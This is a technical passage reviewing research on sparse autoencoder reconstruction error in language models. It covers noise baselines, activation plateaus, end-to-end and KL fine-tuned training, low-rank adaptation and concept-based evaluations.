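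In a third check, the researcher took a single token at position 48 and drew 500 random points, each as far from the original layer 6 activation as the SAE reconstruction was. The researcher compared their KL values with the reconstruction's, then did the same in other contexts. Many reconstructions raised KL about as much as the average random point, and many others raised it far more. Tokens with a large gap between the reconstruction and the random points at one layer tended to have a large gap at other layers too, so some contexts seem to be consistently hard for these SAEs. Rare tokens were no more likely than common ones to have a large gap.

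### Competing explanations

One explanation is that SAEs drop information the model uses. Training for sparsity discourages representing anything present on most tokens. For instance, GPT-2 represents a token's position in about 20 dimensions, so encoding it accurately could take about 20 active latents on every token. An SAE limited to few active latents may leave out some of this information, whereas isotropic noise makes all the information in the activation slightly less precise without removing any. If losing some information completely disrupts the later layers more than adding a little noise to all of it, the reconstruction will do more damage than isotropic noise with the same squared error.

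A more favourable explanation is that even an SAE with the right directions would show the same excess. Suppose later layers read features by measuring the activation along certain directions, and do not respond to changes below some threshold. In 768 dimensions, a random error of length 1 changes the reading along any given direction by about $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.036. With a threshold of 0.1, more than 99% of the readings would change too little to have an effect. An error of the same length along a single feature's direction changes that feature's reading by 1. An SAE that had found every feature but got their strengths slightly wrong would make errors along feature directions, and so would do more damage than isotropic noise.

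The wide variation between tokens is evidence against this being the full explanation, which would imply that nearly every reconstruction should be worse than nearly every random point. An experimenter could test the explanation more directly by slightly changing the strengths of the active latents, without activating any others, and checking whether this causes more KL divergence than random noise of the same length.

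The remaining explanation is that isotropic noise is an unfair comparison. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and the later layers may hardly respond to directions in which activations rarely vary. Much of the isotropic noise lies in those directions. Suppose the model responds equally to $k$ of its $n$ dimensions and ignores the rest, and the SAE's errors lie entirely within those $k$. For small errors, the reconstruction's KL is then $n/k$ times the random point's. A ratio of 2.2 would require GPT-2 to respond to only about 349 of its 768 dimensions, and a ratio of 4.5 to only about 171. Real sensitivities vary by degrees, but the example shows that the measured ratios could arise without a defect in the SAE.

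### Activation plateaus

If later layers suppress small disturbances, a model's output should barely change near a real activation and change faster further away. *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (Heimersheim and Mendel, 2024) found such regions and called them activation plateaus. The experiment changed the last token's activation at an early layer of GPT-2 small, using 10-token pieces of web text, and measured the KL divergence as the change grew.

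Rotating a real activation while keeping its length fixed barely changed the KL until the angle reached about 40 degrees. By comparison, a reconstruction with a cosine similarity of 0.9 lies 26 degrees from the original. The KL rose immediately when the rotation started from artificial points drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations. The model's output therefore seemed less sensitive to perturbations around real activations than around other points in the same general region.

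Plateaus have been linked to the theory of computation in superposition. If features overlap, each active feature produces a small false signal along the directions of others, and the model must suppress these signals before they build up over many layers. Random noise spreads thinly over many features and stays under the threshold below which signals are suppressed, while a change concentrated on a few features crosses it at a smaller size.

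One reply to their report pointed out that plateaus should appear even without superposition. A model that predicts text well must produce similar outputs for similar inputs, so its output can't change much around its usual activations. Heimersheim accepted that the results don't show superposition, but argued that the reply explains why plateaus are useful rather than how the model produces them. In a quick check, perturbing the activation at the last layer instead of an early one removed the earlier difference between directions. This suggests that the effect builds up over the layers and isn't created by the final conversion into probabilities.

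Plateaus make the ratio in the random-point test depend on the size of the error. Under the quadratic approximation for small errors, doubling both errors leaves the ratio unchanged. But as both errors grow, the ratio can rise sharply if the reconstruction error leaves the plateau while the random one is still on it, and it can fall again once both are outside. Two SAEs with different MSEs could therefore have different ratios even if their errors pointed in the same directions.

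### Noise that matches real activations

A fairer baseline should vary in the same directions as activations do. Heimersheim and Mendel had tried to achieve this by moving from the original activation $x$ towards another point $y$, which was either a real activation from unrelated text or a random draw with matching mean and covariance. But a step of length $\alpha$ towards $y$ gives

$$x + \alpha\,\frac{y - x}{\lVert y - x \rVert} = (1 - t)\,x + t\,y, \qquad t = \frac{\alpha}{\lVert y - x \rVert}.$$

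The step adds a fraction of $y$ and removes the same fraction of $x$. If $x$ and $y$ are perpendicular and equally long, half the squared length of the step comes from removing $x$. The comparison is therefore biased against directions that don't remove what the model has already computed about the text.

Lee and Heimersheim removed this component by using two other points:

$$x + \alpha\,\frac{y_1 - y_2}{\lVert y_1 - y_2 \rVert}.$$

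In their covariance-matched mixture, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are independent draws from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real activations. In their real mixture, both are activations from other text. The mean cancels in the subtraction, and what is left varies mostly in the directions in which activations vary. In terms of the sensitivity matrix $\bar{G}$ from the discussion of equal reconstruction errors, the average KL for small errors of length $\epsilon$ is roughly

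$$\frac{\epsilon^2}{2}\,\frac{\text{tr}(\bar{G})}{n} \;\text{ for isotropic noise}, \qquad \frac{\epsilon^2}{2}\,\frac{\text{tr}(\bar{G}\Sigma)}{\text{tr}(\Sigma)} \;\text{ for a mixture},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations. Isotropic noise averages the model's sensitivity over all directions equally, while a mixture gives more weight to the directions that activations use.

They tested these directions on the activations entering layer 6 of GPT-2 small, again with about 2 million tokens. Steps that removed part of the original activation changed the output more than mixtures of the same length, and covariance-matched mixtures changed it more than isotropic noise. Stepping towards a real activation had more effect than stepping towards a random draw, as Heimersheim and Mendel had found, but real and covariance-matched mixtures had nearly the same effect. The earlier difference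 therefore probably came from removing part of the original activation. Heimersheim later added a note to the 2024 plateau report saying he was less confident in its results on sensitive directions. In the note, he didn't withdraw the finding of plateaus around real activations, which came from comparing starting points rather than directions.

When Lee and Heimersheim reran the March 2024 test, they confirmed that reconstructions did much more damage than isotropic noise. The effect of the mixtures was much closer to that of the reconstructions. At layer 6, SAEs with a range of L0 values had nearly the same average KL as the covariance-matched mixture, both in the original experiment's SAEs and in a separately trained set. The match varied considerably at other layers, so their conclusion that SAE errors are no longer "pathologically large" fits layer 6 better than the whole model.

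They also compared only averages, which can hide severe damage in a few contexts. The 500-draw test had found large differences between contexts, so it would be worth repeating with mixtures instead of isotropic noise.

In models with massive activations, one direction can hold nearly all the variance. A covariance-matched mixture used as a baseline would then point almost entirely along that direction and no longer represent ordinary variation. Excluding the first position, or normalising the activations before computing the covariance, would reduce this problem.

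### Extending the error

A single comparison at distance $\epsilon$ gives one point on a curve. Lee and Heimersheim traced the rest by moving from the original activation in the direction of the SAE's error, $\hat{x} - x$, past the reconstruction to a distance of 101. For scale, two real activations at this layer are about 82 apart on average.

For ordinary SAEs, the KL stayed low at short distances and then rose roughly linearly. The curves lay close to those of the covariance-matched mixture over the whole range, which is stronger evidence than the match at a single distance. SAEs with fewer active latents had more damaging error directions.

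End-to-end SAEs, which learn to preserve the model's output distribution, gave a very different curve, with KL staying low until a length of about 50 and then rising sharply. The low KL is consistent with their training objective. These SAEs tend to have a large squared error but a small KL, so much of their error must lie in directions that hardly affect the later layers. The sharp rise may occur because training rewards a low KL at the reconstruction but does not constrain points beyond it.

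The end-to-end curves show that an SAE's error can also be less harmful than expected from its length. An SAE trained on the model's output can achieve a low ratio to random noise while discarding a large part of the activation, so a low ratio isn't evidence of an accurate reconstruction.

### Perturbing along latents

Researchers have also used these tests on the SAE's dictionary directions, which can matter to the model even if the SAE's errors are harmless, and vice versa. Lee and Heimersheim found that moving GPT-2's activations along the direction of a latent inactive in the current text changed the output more than isotropic noise did. Whether it also changed the output more than a covariance-matched mixture depended on the SAE. Latents from sparser SAEs had larger effects. At similar L0 values, latents from SAEs trained only on the model's output had the smallest effect, which is surprising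 because those SAEs were trained to preserve that output. Lee and Heimersheim suggest that these latents' directions are spread more evenly through the activation space, and so resemble isotropic noise.

Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, built artificial activations by swapping each active latent for another that was active about equally often. The plateaus around these activations were weaker than those around real ones, even when the researchers also matched the angles between latents. Reconstruction error contributed little to the difference. The plateaus therefore seem to depend on which latents occur together, not just on how many are active or how strongly.

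*Finding features in transformers*, a preliminary report from March 2026, extended the tests to larger models, namely Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-1.7B. The researchers computed "contrastive directions" by averaging the difference between activations on matched prompts, such as English sentences and their Mandarin equivalents. A small step along a contrastive direction strongly changed later activations. In most cases, steps along SAE latents had to be about as large as steps along random differences between activations to have a similar effect. The researchers took this as evidence that SAEs don't find the features the models use.

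Three months later, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, reached a more favourable result with a different test. They asked whether a direction has more effect than a mixture of it and another direction of the same kind. For two directions, they measured how far they could rotate the activation before the response passed a threshold, then repeated this for mixtures of the two. Let $a$ and $b$ be the components of the step along the two directions when a mixture reaches the threshold, each divided by the step needed along that direction alone. They fitted the curve

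$$a^p + b^p = 1.$$

Mixtures are as effective as pure directions if $p = 2$, but need a longer step if $p$ is larger. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* gives an average $p$ of 2.42 for contrastive directions, 2.28 for SAE latents and 2.05 for random differences between activations. With an exponent of 2.28, an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs a step about 4% longer than either direction alone, compared with less than 1% for 2.05.

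The two results are compatible because the second test divides out the model's sensitivity to each direction. A latent can need as large a step as random noise and still have slightly more effect than its mixtures with other latents. But the difference is small, and the evidence for SAEs comes from 33 highly active latents in one SAE at an early layer of Gemma-2-9B. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also searched for directions with the highest $p$, and some of those they found didn't otherwise behave like features. These studies test steps along latents rather than reconstruction errors, so they don't settle whether the ratios found in GPT-2 hold in larger models.

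### What a matching baseline means

An SAE that matches the mixture baseline may still be missing features. If activations are weighted sums of feature directions, an SAE that drops some features leaves an error of $\sum_i f_i d_i$ over the dropped features. The difference between two activations is also a weighted sum of feature directions, so an SAE that lost real features could produce about as much KL as a mixture does. Matching the baseline removes the reason to think that SAE errors are unusually harmful, but the remaining KL may still matter.

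When an SAE drops a feature, it removes something the model was using on that text, whereas a mixture mostly adds or subtracts features from unrelated text. Lee and Heimersheim found that removing part of the original activation is especially damaging, so dropped features could push the reconstruction's KL above the mixture's. This might explain the layers where a gap remains, but they didn't test it.

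Matching the covariance doesn't fully reproduce real activations either. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, compared real activations in three 7- and 8-billion-parameter models with random draws that had the same mean and covariance. Real activations usually grew longer as they passed through the layers, while the artificial ones often shrank. At the layer that best separated the two in each model, a real activation grew more than an artificial one 96.5% to 99.7% of the time. As the artificial activations passed through more layers, their growth rate approached that of real activations, which Finlayson and colleagues interpret as error correction. A covariance-matched baseline is more realistic than isotropic noise, but it omits structure that these models respond to. The missing structure made little difference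 to the average KL of mixtures in GPT-2, but it may matter more elsewhere.

The March 2024 result still shows that SAE errors are structured, since errors in random directions would have matched the isotropic baseline. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that part of the error in SAEs for Gemma-2-9B was linearly predictable, which also supports this. But any error made of feature directions should have a larger effect than isotropic noise, so a larger effect doesn't by itself indicate a defect.

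For the same reason, the ratio is a poor target for improving SAEs. Suppose an SAE's error causes four times as much KL divergence as isotropic noise of the same length. Adding independent isotropic noise of that length to the SAE's reconstructions would double the squared error and, for small errors, raise the KL by 25%. The ratio would fall from 4 to 2.5, however, because the KL from random noise matched to the new error's length would also double. A researcher using the ratio to compare SAEs would prefer the noisier one, even though it preserves the model's predictions less well.

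## Training autoencoders to match the model's output

Squared error does not measure which of an SAE's errors the later layers will amplify. Researchers can account for this by inserting the SAE into the running model during training and using the KL divergence as the loss. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor et al., 2024) introduced this method for SAEs and called it end-to-end training. On GPT-2 small, it cut the loss increase by more than half at the same number of active latents. However, an SAE trained this way can match the model's output while changing what happens in the layers between the SAE and the output.

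### Three training losses

Braun and colleagues compared SAEs trained with three losses, called local, KL-only and downstream here:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{local}} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \phi\,\lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL-only}} = \text{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \phi\,\lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{downstream}} = \text{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \phi\,\lVert f(x) \rVert_1 + \frac{\beta}{L - \ell} \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L-1} \lVert \hat{x}^{(k)} - x^{(k)} \rVert_2^2$$

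Here $y$ and $\hat{y}$ are the next-token distributions before and after substitution, $\phi$ is the weight of the sparsity penalty, $L$ is the number of layers and $\ell$ is the SAE's layer. The activation at a later layer $k$ is $x^{(k)}$ in the original run and $\hat{x}^{(k)}$ in the run with the SAE. The notation $\text{KL}(\hat{y}, y)$ does not specify the direction of the divergence, but the two directions give nearly the same value when errors are small.

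The KL-only loss doesn't require the reconstruction to resemble the activation. The downstream loss adds squared error at the layers after the SAE, but not at the SAE's own layer. The SAE can therefore discard anything that doesn't affect the later layers, but the loss rises if their activations change.

### Gradients through a frozen model

Let $g$ be the gradient of the reconstruction or KL term with respect to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The gradient for an active latent's direction is $f_i\,g$, and the gradient for its strength is $d_i \cdot g$. Apart from the sparsity penalty, everything the SAE learns therefore comes through $g$. For the local loss and for $D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\Vert\, Q)$, it is

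$$g_{\text{local}} = 2(\hat{x} - x), \qquad g_{\text{KL}} = J^\top(q - p) \approx G(\hat{x} - x),$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the vectors of probabilities before and after substitution, $J$ is the matrix of derivatives from activation to logits, and $G$ is the sensitivity matrix from the discussion of equal reconstruction errors. The approximation holds for small errors at a single position.

In the earlier made-up example, $G$ was diagonal with entries 4 and 0.01. If the reconstruction is too high by 0.1 in both coordinates, the local gradient is $(0.2, 0.2)$ and the KL gradient is $(0.4, 0.001)$. Local training corrects both coordinates equally, while KL training corrects the first and barely changes the second.

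To compute the KL gradient, the training program does both runs of the substitution test, then backpropagates from the output to the SAE. It doesn't change the language model's weights, but the backward pass must still pass through every layer above the SAE. The program also has to keep each passage's tokens together and rerun the model for every SAE, whereas local training can shuffle and reuse stored activations.

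Karvonen estimates how much extra compute end-to-end training needs for six SAEs at a model's middle layer. Two forward passes and one backward pass take about four times as much compute as a single forward pass. Local training could stop halfway through the model, which halves its compute, and could use the same activations for all six SAEs, which divides it by a further six. End-to-end training may therefore need up to 48 times as much compute to produce the activations and gradients. Total training time grows by a smaller factor because it also includes the work of updating the SAEs.

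For single SAEs on GPT-2 small, Braun and colleagues found a much smaller difference in training time. KL-only training took 3.3 times as long as local training at layer 2, 2.4 times at layer 6 and 1.9 times at layer 10. An SAE near the end of the model has fewer layers after it, so its backward pass is shorter.

### Results on GPT-2 small

Braun and colleagues gave each SAE 46,080 latents and trained it on 400,000 passages of 1,024 tokens. They varied the sparsity penalty, then picked three SAEs at layer 6 with similar loss increases for closer study:

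| Training loss | L0 | Latents in use | Loss increase (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| KL-only | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Downstream | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The KL-only SAE used 40% as many active latents as the local SAE for the same increase in loss. At equal L0, for values between 50 and 300, both end-to-end methods raised the loss by less than 45% as much as the local SAE. Results were similar at layer 2, but the advantage was smaller at layer 10, where a local SAE with an L0 of 75 raised the loss by 0.202 nats and a KL-only SAE with an L0 of 62 raised it by 0.131 nats.

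Extra training compute doesn't explain the difference. Neither a dictionary two thirds larger nor twice as much training data noticeably improved the local SAEs. But the comparison used ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, which degrade the model's output more than TopK SAEs do at the same squared error. End-to-end training therefore had more to correct than it would with a newer design.

The end-to-end SAEs also had fewer near-duplicate latents. The local SAE at layer 6 had separate latents for "by" in phrases such as "led by", "stop by" and "posted by", while the downstream SAE had latents that responded to "by" or "from" in many contexts. Such fine distinctions can reduce squared error even if the later layers make little use of them.

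The direction along which GPT-2's layer 10 activations vary most shows this more directly. The variation comes mainly from the huge activation at the first position, where both SAEs reproduced the component along this direction well. At other positions, the local SAE still reproduced it closely, but the downstream SAE's output correlated with the original at only 0.26. To test whether this mattered, Braun and colleagues replaced the component at every position except the first with values from other text. The resulting KL divergence was only 0.01 nats, lower than for any other of the 30 directions with the most variation. In a map of the two dictionaries, one region pointing away from this direction contained 593 latents from the local SAE and 2 from the downstream SAE, so the local SAE had apparently used hundreds of latents to represent something that hardly affected the model's output.

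### The pathway problem

An SAE trained to match the model's output can still change how the model computes it. Suppose a text mentions Paris and later says "The capital of France is", which the model completes by recalling the fact. An SAE could lose the signal that triggers the recall but strengthen one that makes an attention head copy "Paris" from earlier in the text. The prediction would be unchanged, but a researcher who traced it through the SAE's latents would describe a mechanism that the original model didn't use.

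Braun and colleagues looked for this by comparing later activations with and without the SAE. The KL-only SAE produced a much larger squared error than the local SAE at every later layer, even though both raised the loss equally. The downstream SAE produced almost the same error as the local SAE in the last layers. The extra term therefore removed most of the divergence in later activations without making loss or sparsity much worse.

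Part of the difference is in scale. At positions after the first, the KL-only SAE's reconstructions at layer 6 averaged 31% of the length of the original activations, compared with 56% for the downstream SAE and 92% for the local one. Each later layer normalises the residual stream before using it, so a short vector can produce nearly the same output as a long one. The sparsity penalty pushes feature strengths down, and a loss on the output does little to counteract this.

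The shrinkage still does some harm, because each later sublayer adds its own output to the shortened residual stream, where it counts for more than usual relative to what was already there. Scale also explains only part of the divergence. When Braun and colleagues normalised the activations before comparing them, the end-to-end SAEs diverged much less, but the KL-only SAE still diverged most.

Repeating training from another random starting point produced similar latents with the local and downstream methods, but quite different ones with the KL-only method. Many dictionaries can therefore produce nearly the same output, and a low KL is little help in choosing among them. This is evidence against KL-only training finding the model's own features, since two very different dictionaries are unlikely to both be right. The late, sharp rise in the perturbation curves of end-to-end SAEs also suggests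 that training on the output only partly constrains the later layers.

### A short fine-tune

Much of the benefit is available with far less compute. In March 2025, Karvonen trained SAEs on squared error and added KL divergence only for the last 25 million tokens, which is 0.5% to 10% of a typical training run. This reduced the loss increase by 20% to 50%, so an SAE that had raised the model's loss by 0.10 nats would then raise it by 0.05 to 0.08.

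The loss for this final stage, apart from any sparsity penalty, is

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\text{KL}\right), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\text{KL} + 10^{-8}},$$

with $\alpha$ recalculated for every batch. If the squared error is 100 and the KL is 0.2, then $\alpha$ is 500, both terms contribute 100, and half their sum is again 100. The total therefore stays on the scale of the original squared error, and any sparsity penalty keeps its relative weight. The gradient calculation has to treat $\alpha$ as a constant. Otherwise $\alpha\,\text{KL}$ would simply be another copy of the squared error, and the SAE would learn nothing from the KL term.

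Braun and colleagues set $\beta$ by hand, using 2.5 at layers 2 and 6 but 0.05 at layer 10. Automatic balancing avoids this manual tuning, which matters because Karvonen found that squared error could be 50 to 1,000 times as large as the KL, depending on the model, the layer and the scaling of the activations. His squared-error term also applies at the SAE's own layer rather than at later ones. This keeps the reconstruction close to the activation, but gives the SAE less freedom to discard information that later layers don't use. When he removed the squared-error term from the fine-tuning, the loss on new text hardly changed, but the reconstruction became much worse.

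Karvonen compared the fine-tune with end-to-end training from scratch, using TopK SAEs with about 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B and 500 million tokens for each. He trained the end-to-end SAEs on squared error at their own layer as well as the KL. With 40, 80 or 160 active latents, the fine-tuned SAEs did as well or better in about half the time. With 20, they did worse but were still improving when training stopped. With 160, SAEs trained on squared error alone matched the end-to-end SAEs or slightly beat them. The large advantage of end-to-end training on GPT-2 therefore doesn't carry over to every SAE, and it seems to depend on how much the local SAE degrades the model's output.

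### Adapting the model instead

*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (Chen, Engels and Tegmark) instead changes the language model and keeps the SAE fixed. The method adds a small correction to each weight matrix $W$, so that a layer computes $Wx + ABx$ instead of $Wx$. $A$ has $r$ columns and $B$ has $r$ rows, where $r$ is the rank of the correction. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, a rank-2 correction has 4,000 numbers instead of a million. Training adjusts only $A$ and $B$, to minimise the KL divergence between the adapted model with the SAE and the original model without it.

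With 15 million training tokens, low-rank adaptation closed 30% to 55% of the loss gap for Gemma Scope SAEs and worked best on larger models. It also reduced the damage from inserting several SAEs at once. With seven SAEs inserted in Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered cross-entropy from 7.83 to 2.78 nats.

Low-rank adaptation was much faster than end-to-end training. On Gemma-2-2B, a TopK SAE with an adapted model reached a loss of 2.57 nats in 12 hours, while an end-to-end SAE took 243 hours. On Llama-3.2-1B, however, the end-to-end SAE eventually reached a lower loss, 2.67 nats against 2.70. The end-to-end SAEs may have been at a disadvantage, because Chen and colleagues didn't tune the learning rate for these SAEs and stopped training them before they had clearly converged.

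Adaptation doesn't seem to cause a pathway problem. The adapted model's activations after the SAE were slightly closer to the original ones than the unadapted model's were. However, the improvement was uneven, and the loss got worse on 37% of tokens.

The main objection to adapting the model is that the researcher ends up explaining a different model. Without an SAE, the adapted models scored about as well as the originals on most benchmarks, but Gemma-2-9B fell from 70.0% to 68.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. With the SAE inserted, adaptation raised that model's score from 64.2% to 65.7%, only about a quarter of the accuracy lost by inserting the SAE. The change to the weights may not matter to someone who will always run the model with the SAE, but fine-tuning the SAE is safer for investigating how an existing model reached an answer, because it leaves the model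 unchanged.

Fine-tuning the SAE also preserved the output slightly better than adapting every layer of the model when Karvonen ran both methods for 25 million tokens on the same Gemma-2-2B SAE. It did much better than adapting only the layers after the SAE. Adapting only those layers is safer for SAEs without a fixed number of active latents, because adapters placed before such an SAE could reduce the loss by changing how many latents are active.

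### One error, several corrections

If two methods correct different errors, using both should give roughly the sum of their gains. Suppose an SAE raises the loss by 0.10 nats, fine-tuning alone removes 0.04 of this, and another correction alone removes 0.024. Using both should remove about 0.064 nats if they correct different errors, but only about 0.04 if they correct the same error.

Karvonen added a low-rank linear correction or a very small neural network after the SAE. Either one alone achieved about 60% of the gain from fine-tuning, but adding one to an SAE he had already fine-tuned gave almost no further improvement.

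Karvonen also fine-tuned an SAE through low-rank corrections to its own weights, and a rank-2 correction gave more than half the benefit of a full fine-tune. A full fine-tune can move each of about 65,000 latent directions independently, but a rank-2 correction to the decoder can only add combinations of the same two vectors to them. For any given set of latent strengths, it can shift the reconstruction only within a single plane. If the correctable error came from thousands of missing features, each with its own direction, such a limited change probably couldn't fix half of it. Karvonen concludes that SAEs trained on squared error share an error that is simple to correct.

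Chen and colleagues found that applying low-rank adaptation to only the layer directly after the SAE gave 88% of the improvement from adapting all the later layers. We would expect this if the SAE's output has a systematic fault that the next layer can undo.

Nobody has identified the fault. The later layers may be especially sensitive to a few directions, and training on squared error may leave too much of the error there. Moving the error out of those directions would then reduce the KL a lot without requiring new latents. The gains could also overlap because each method removes whatever is easy to remove, leaving the same difficult remainder for the others.

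In either case, only part of the error is correctable, since 50% to 80% of the loss increase remains after a full fine-tune. The evidence that the gains overlap comes from one SAE at one layer of Gemma-2-2B. Still, it shows that a minor adjustment can reduce KL by this much, so the reduction isn't evidence that the SAE has found more of the model's features.

### Does a lower KL mean better latents?

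Latents are useful if they correspond to something a researcher can recognise or change. SAEBench tests this in several ways:

- Sparse probing measures how well a classifier can detect a labelled concept from a single latent or a few of them.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) starts with classifiers for several concepts. The score is high if deleting the latents linked to one concept harms that concept's classifier but not the others.
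- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that relies partly on a misleading cue, such as a person's gender when it should detect their profession. The score is high if deleting the latents for the cue makes the classifier rely on the intended concept.
- RAVEL tests whether changing some latents alters one fact in the model's output and leaves related facts alone. An edit might change the country a city is in without changing the language spoken there.
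- Absorption measures how often a latent for a general concept fails to respond because a more specific latent has taken over that case.
- Unlearning tests whether suppressing latents removes a body of knowledge from the model without harming its other abilities.

Karvonen ran these tests on SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. The table below lists the changes he highlights. The first two columns compare SAEs before and after fine-tuning on 15 million tokens, and the third compares end-to-end SAEs with SAEs trained on squared error.

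| Test | ReLU, fine-tuned | TopK, fine-tuned | TopK, end-to-end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse probing | Better | – | – |
| RAVEL | Better | Worse | Worse |
| SCR | Worse | Better | Worse |
| TPP | Worse | Better | Worse |
| Absorption | – | – | Worse |
| Unlearning | – | Worse | – |

The effects were larger for the ReLU SAEs than for the TopK SAEs, where they were small and inconsistent. In the separate comparison with end-to-end training, fine-tuning slightly lowered TPP and SCR. Lowering KL therefore didn't reliably improve the latents.

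The end-to-end SAEs are the clearest case, because their loss increase was similar to that of the fine-tuned SAEs but they scored notably lower on four tests. Karvonen suggests that the lack of shuffling might be responsible, since neighbouring tokens make each training batch repetitive. But the SAEs trained on squared error in this experiment saw the text in the same unshuffled order, so the order alone can't explain the difference. A larger batch, which should make the data less repetitive, also had little effect when he tried it in the fine-tune.

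Low-rank adaptation can improve the concept scores without changing the dictionary. For one SAE on Gemma-2-2B, *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that adaptation raised average TPP from 0.111 to 0.145 and average SCR from 0.289 to 0.314, while absorption and an automated interpretability rating got very slightly worse. The SAE's weights were frozen, so the gains came from changing the model around it. These scores measure how well an SAE and a model work together, so an improvement doesn't necessarily mean that the SAE found better latents.

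Braun and colleagues had reported a more favourable result on interpretability. One language model wrote an explanation of each latent from examples where it was most active, and another used the explanation to predict the latent's activation on other text. At similar L0, downstream and local latents scored the same. At similar loss, downstream latents scored higher at layers 2 and 6, with no clear difference at layer 10. But the downstream SAEs had far fewer active latents in that comparison, which may explain their higher scores. The result doesn't cover KL-only SAEs, which had the more serious pathway problem.

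Other ways of improving what the reconstruction preserves haven't reliably produced clearer latents either. Deshpande's decoder-preserving SAEs, which slightly reduced the output KL on GPT-2, were no better for sparse probing in a test on Pythia-160M. Across 60 groups of concepts, classifiers limited to five latents scored 0.004 lower than with an ordinary SAE, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That difference is tiny, and the test compared only one pair of SAEs.

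### The Goodhart dispute

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. An SAE trained on squared error can preserve the output only by representing the activation well, so a low KL is some evidence that its latents are good. An SAE trained on KL can lower it in any way the later layers allow, so its low KL may come from better latents, a different pathway or a small correction that has little to do with the latents.

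Braun and colleagues anticipated this objection. They reply that interpretability should prefer explanations that account for more of a network's performance, so it makes sense to optimise for that directly. This is a good defence of the training method, since functional fidelity is itself part of what researchers want. But it doesn't make KL a good test of latents trained to minimise it. Their KL-only SAEs matched the output well but disrupted later activations, which they discovered by measuring those activations separately from the training loss. The loss for the downstream SAEs included that measurement, so evidence about their latents has to come from elsewhere, such as whether repeated training finds the same ones.

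Karvonen also defends the low concept scores, noting that the tests favour latents that are easy to interpret and cleanly separated, while the variables a model uses may be more entangled. If a model represents a city's country and language partly with the same variables, a faithful SAE should do badly on RAVEL. An SAE that separated the two would score higher but describe the model less accurately.

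This is possible, but there is little evidence for it so far. A faithful dictionary should at least be stable from one training run to the next, and KL-only dictionaries weren't. RAVEL is also harder to dismiss than sparse probing, because it measures whether changes to the latents have the intended effects on the model's answers. To settle the matter, researchers would need a model whose variables they already knew, so that they could check which SAE recovered them. Without such a test, they can't tell from low scores alone whether a dictionary is bad or faithful but untidy.

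### Output training with stronger constraints

Later work has tried to make it harder to match the output for the wrong reasons. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) trains on the model's output but decomposes its weights instead of its activations. Its method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces and estimates which pieces matter for each token. The output has to stay close to the original model's when training switches off the other pieces, fully or partly and in many combinations, including ones chosen to disrupt the output as much as possible. A decomposition that matched the output only because of a lucky combination of pieces would tend to fail this test.

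Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, and compared it with transcoders. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but its latents predict the output of an MLP sublayer from the sublayer's input. When each method used its standard training loss, VPD preserved the model's output better than the transcoders at the same sparsity. This comparison gave VPD an advantage, because standard transcoders train on squared error. When the researchers trained and tested the methods on a range of objectives, VPD no longer had a clear lead. But unlike VPD, the transcoders overfitted to whichever objective they had trained on.

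Bushnaq and colleagues also measured how coherent the latents were by giving a language model several examples that activated a latent and one that didn't, and asking it to pick the odd one out. The model succeeded less often with end-to-end transcoders than with VPD's pieces or with transcoders trained on squared error, at least when the researchers ignored pieces with very low estimated importance. This agrees with Karvonen's finding that end-to-end training can produce less recognisable latents. It also suggests that training on the output isn't enough to cause this, since VPD does that too. VPD differs from a transcoder in too many ways for the comparison to show whether its resistance to switching off pieces made the difference.

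That resistance has limits. A search for the most harmful combination of supposedly unimportant pieces raised the KL divergence to 0.83 nats after 20 steps, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a faithful decomposition needn't withstand every attack, but it's still an open question how much it should withstand.

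## What the reconstruction error contains

Fine-tuning on the model's output leaves at least half of an SAE's loss increase in place, so at least that much comes from errors that a small adjustment can't fix. These errors may arise because the dictionary has no direction for a feature the model uses, or because the encoder activates the wrong latents or the right ones at the wrong strength. The activation may also contain something that no sum of a few fixed directions can represent, such as noise.

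Suppose an activation consists of a "French" direction at strength 5, a "law" direction at strength 3 and some noise. An SAE with no law latent leaves $3d_{\text{law}}$ in the error. An SAE that sets its French latent to 4 leaves $d_{\text{French}}$, and one that activates a finance latent at 3 instead of the law latent leaves $3d_{\text{law}} - 3d_{\text{finance}}$. All of them also leave the noise. A wider dictionary might add the missing law latent, but it wouldn't fix a bad encoder, and neither a wider dictionary nor a better encoder would remove the noise. MSE combines all these errors into one number, so finding their sources takes further experiments.

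### Latents at the wrong strength

An L1 penalty makes the wrong strength optimal. Take an activation $x = a\,d$, which is a single feature at strength $a$ along a direction $d$ of length 1, and an SAE latent with the same direction. If the latent's strength is $f$, the training loss is

$$(a - f)^2 + \lambda f.$$

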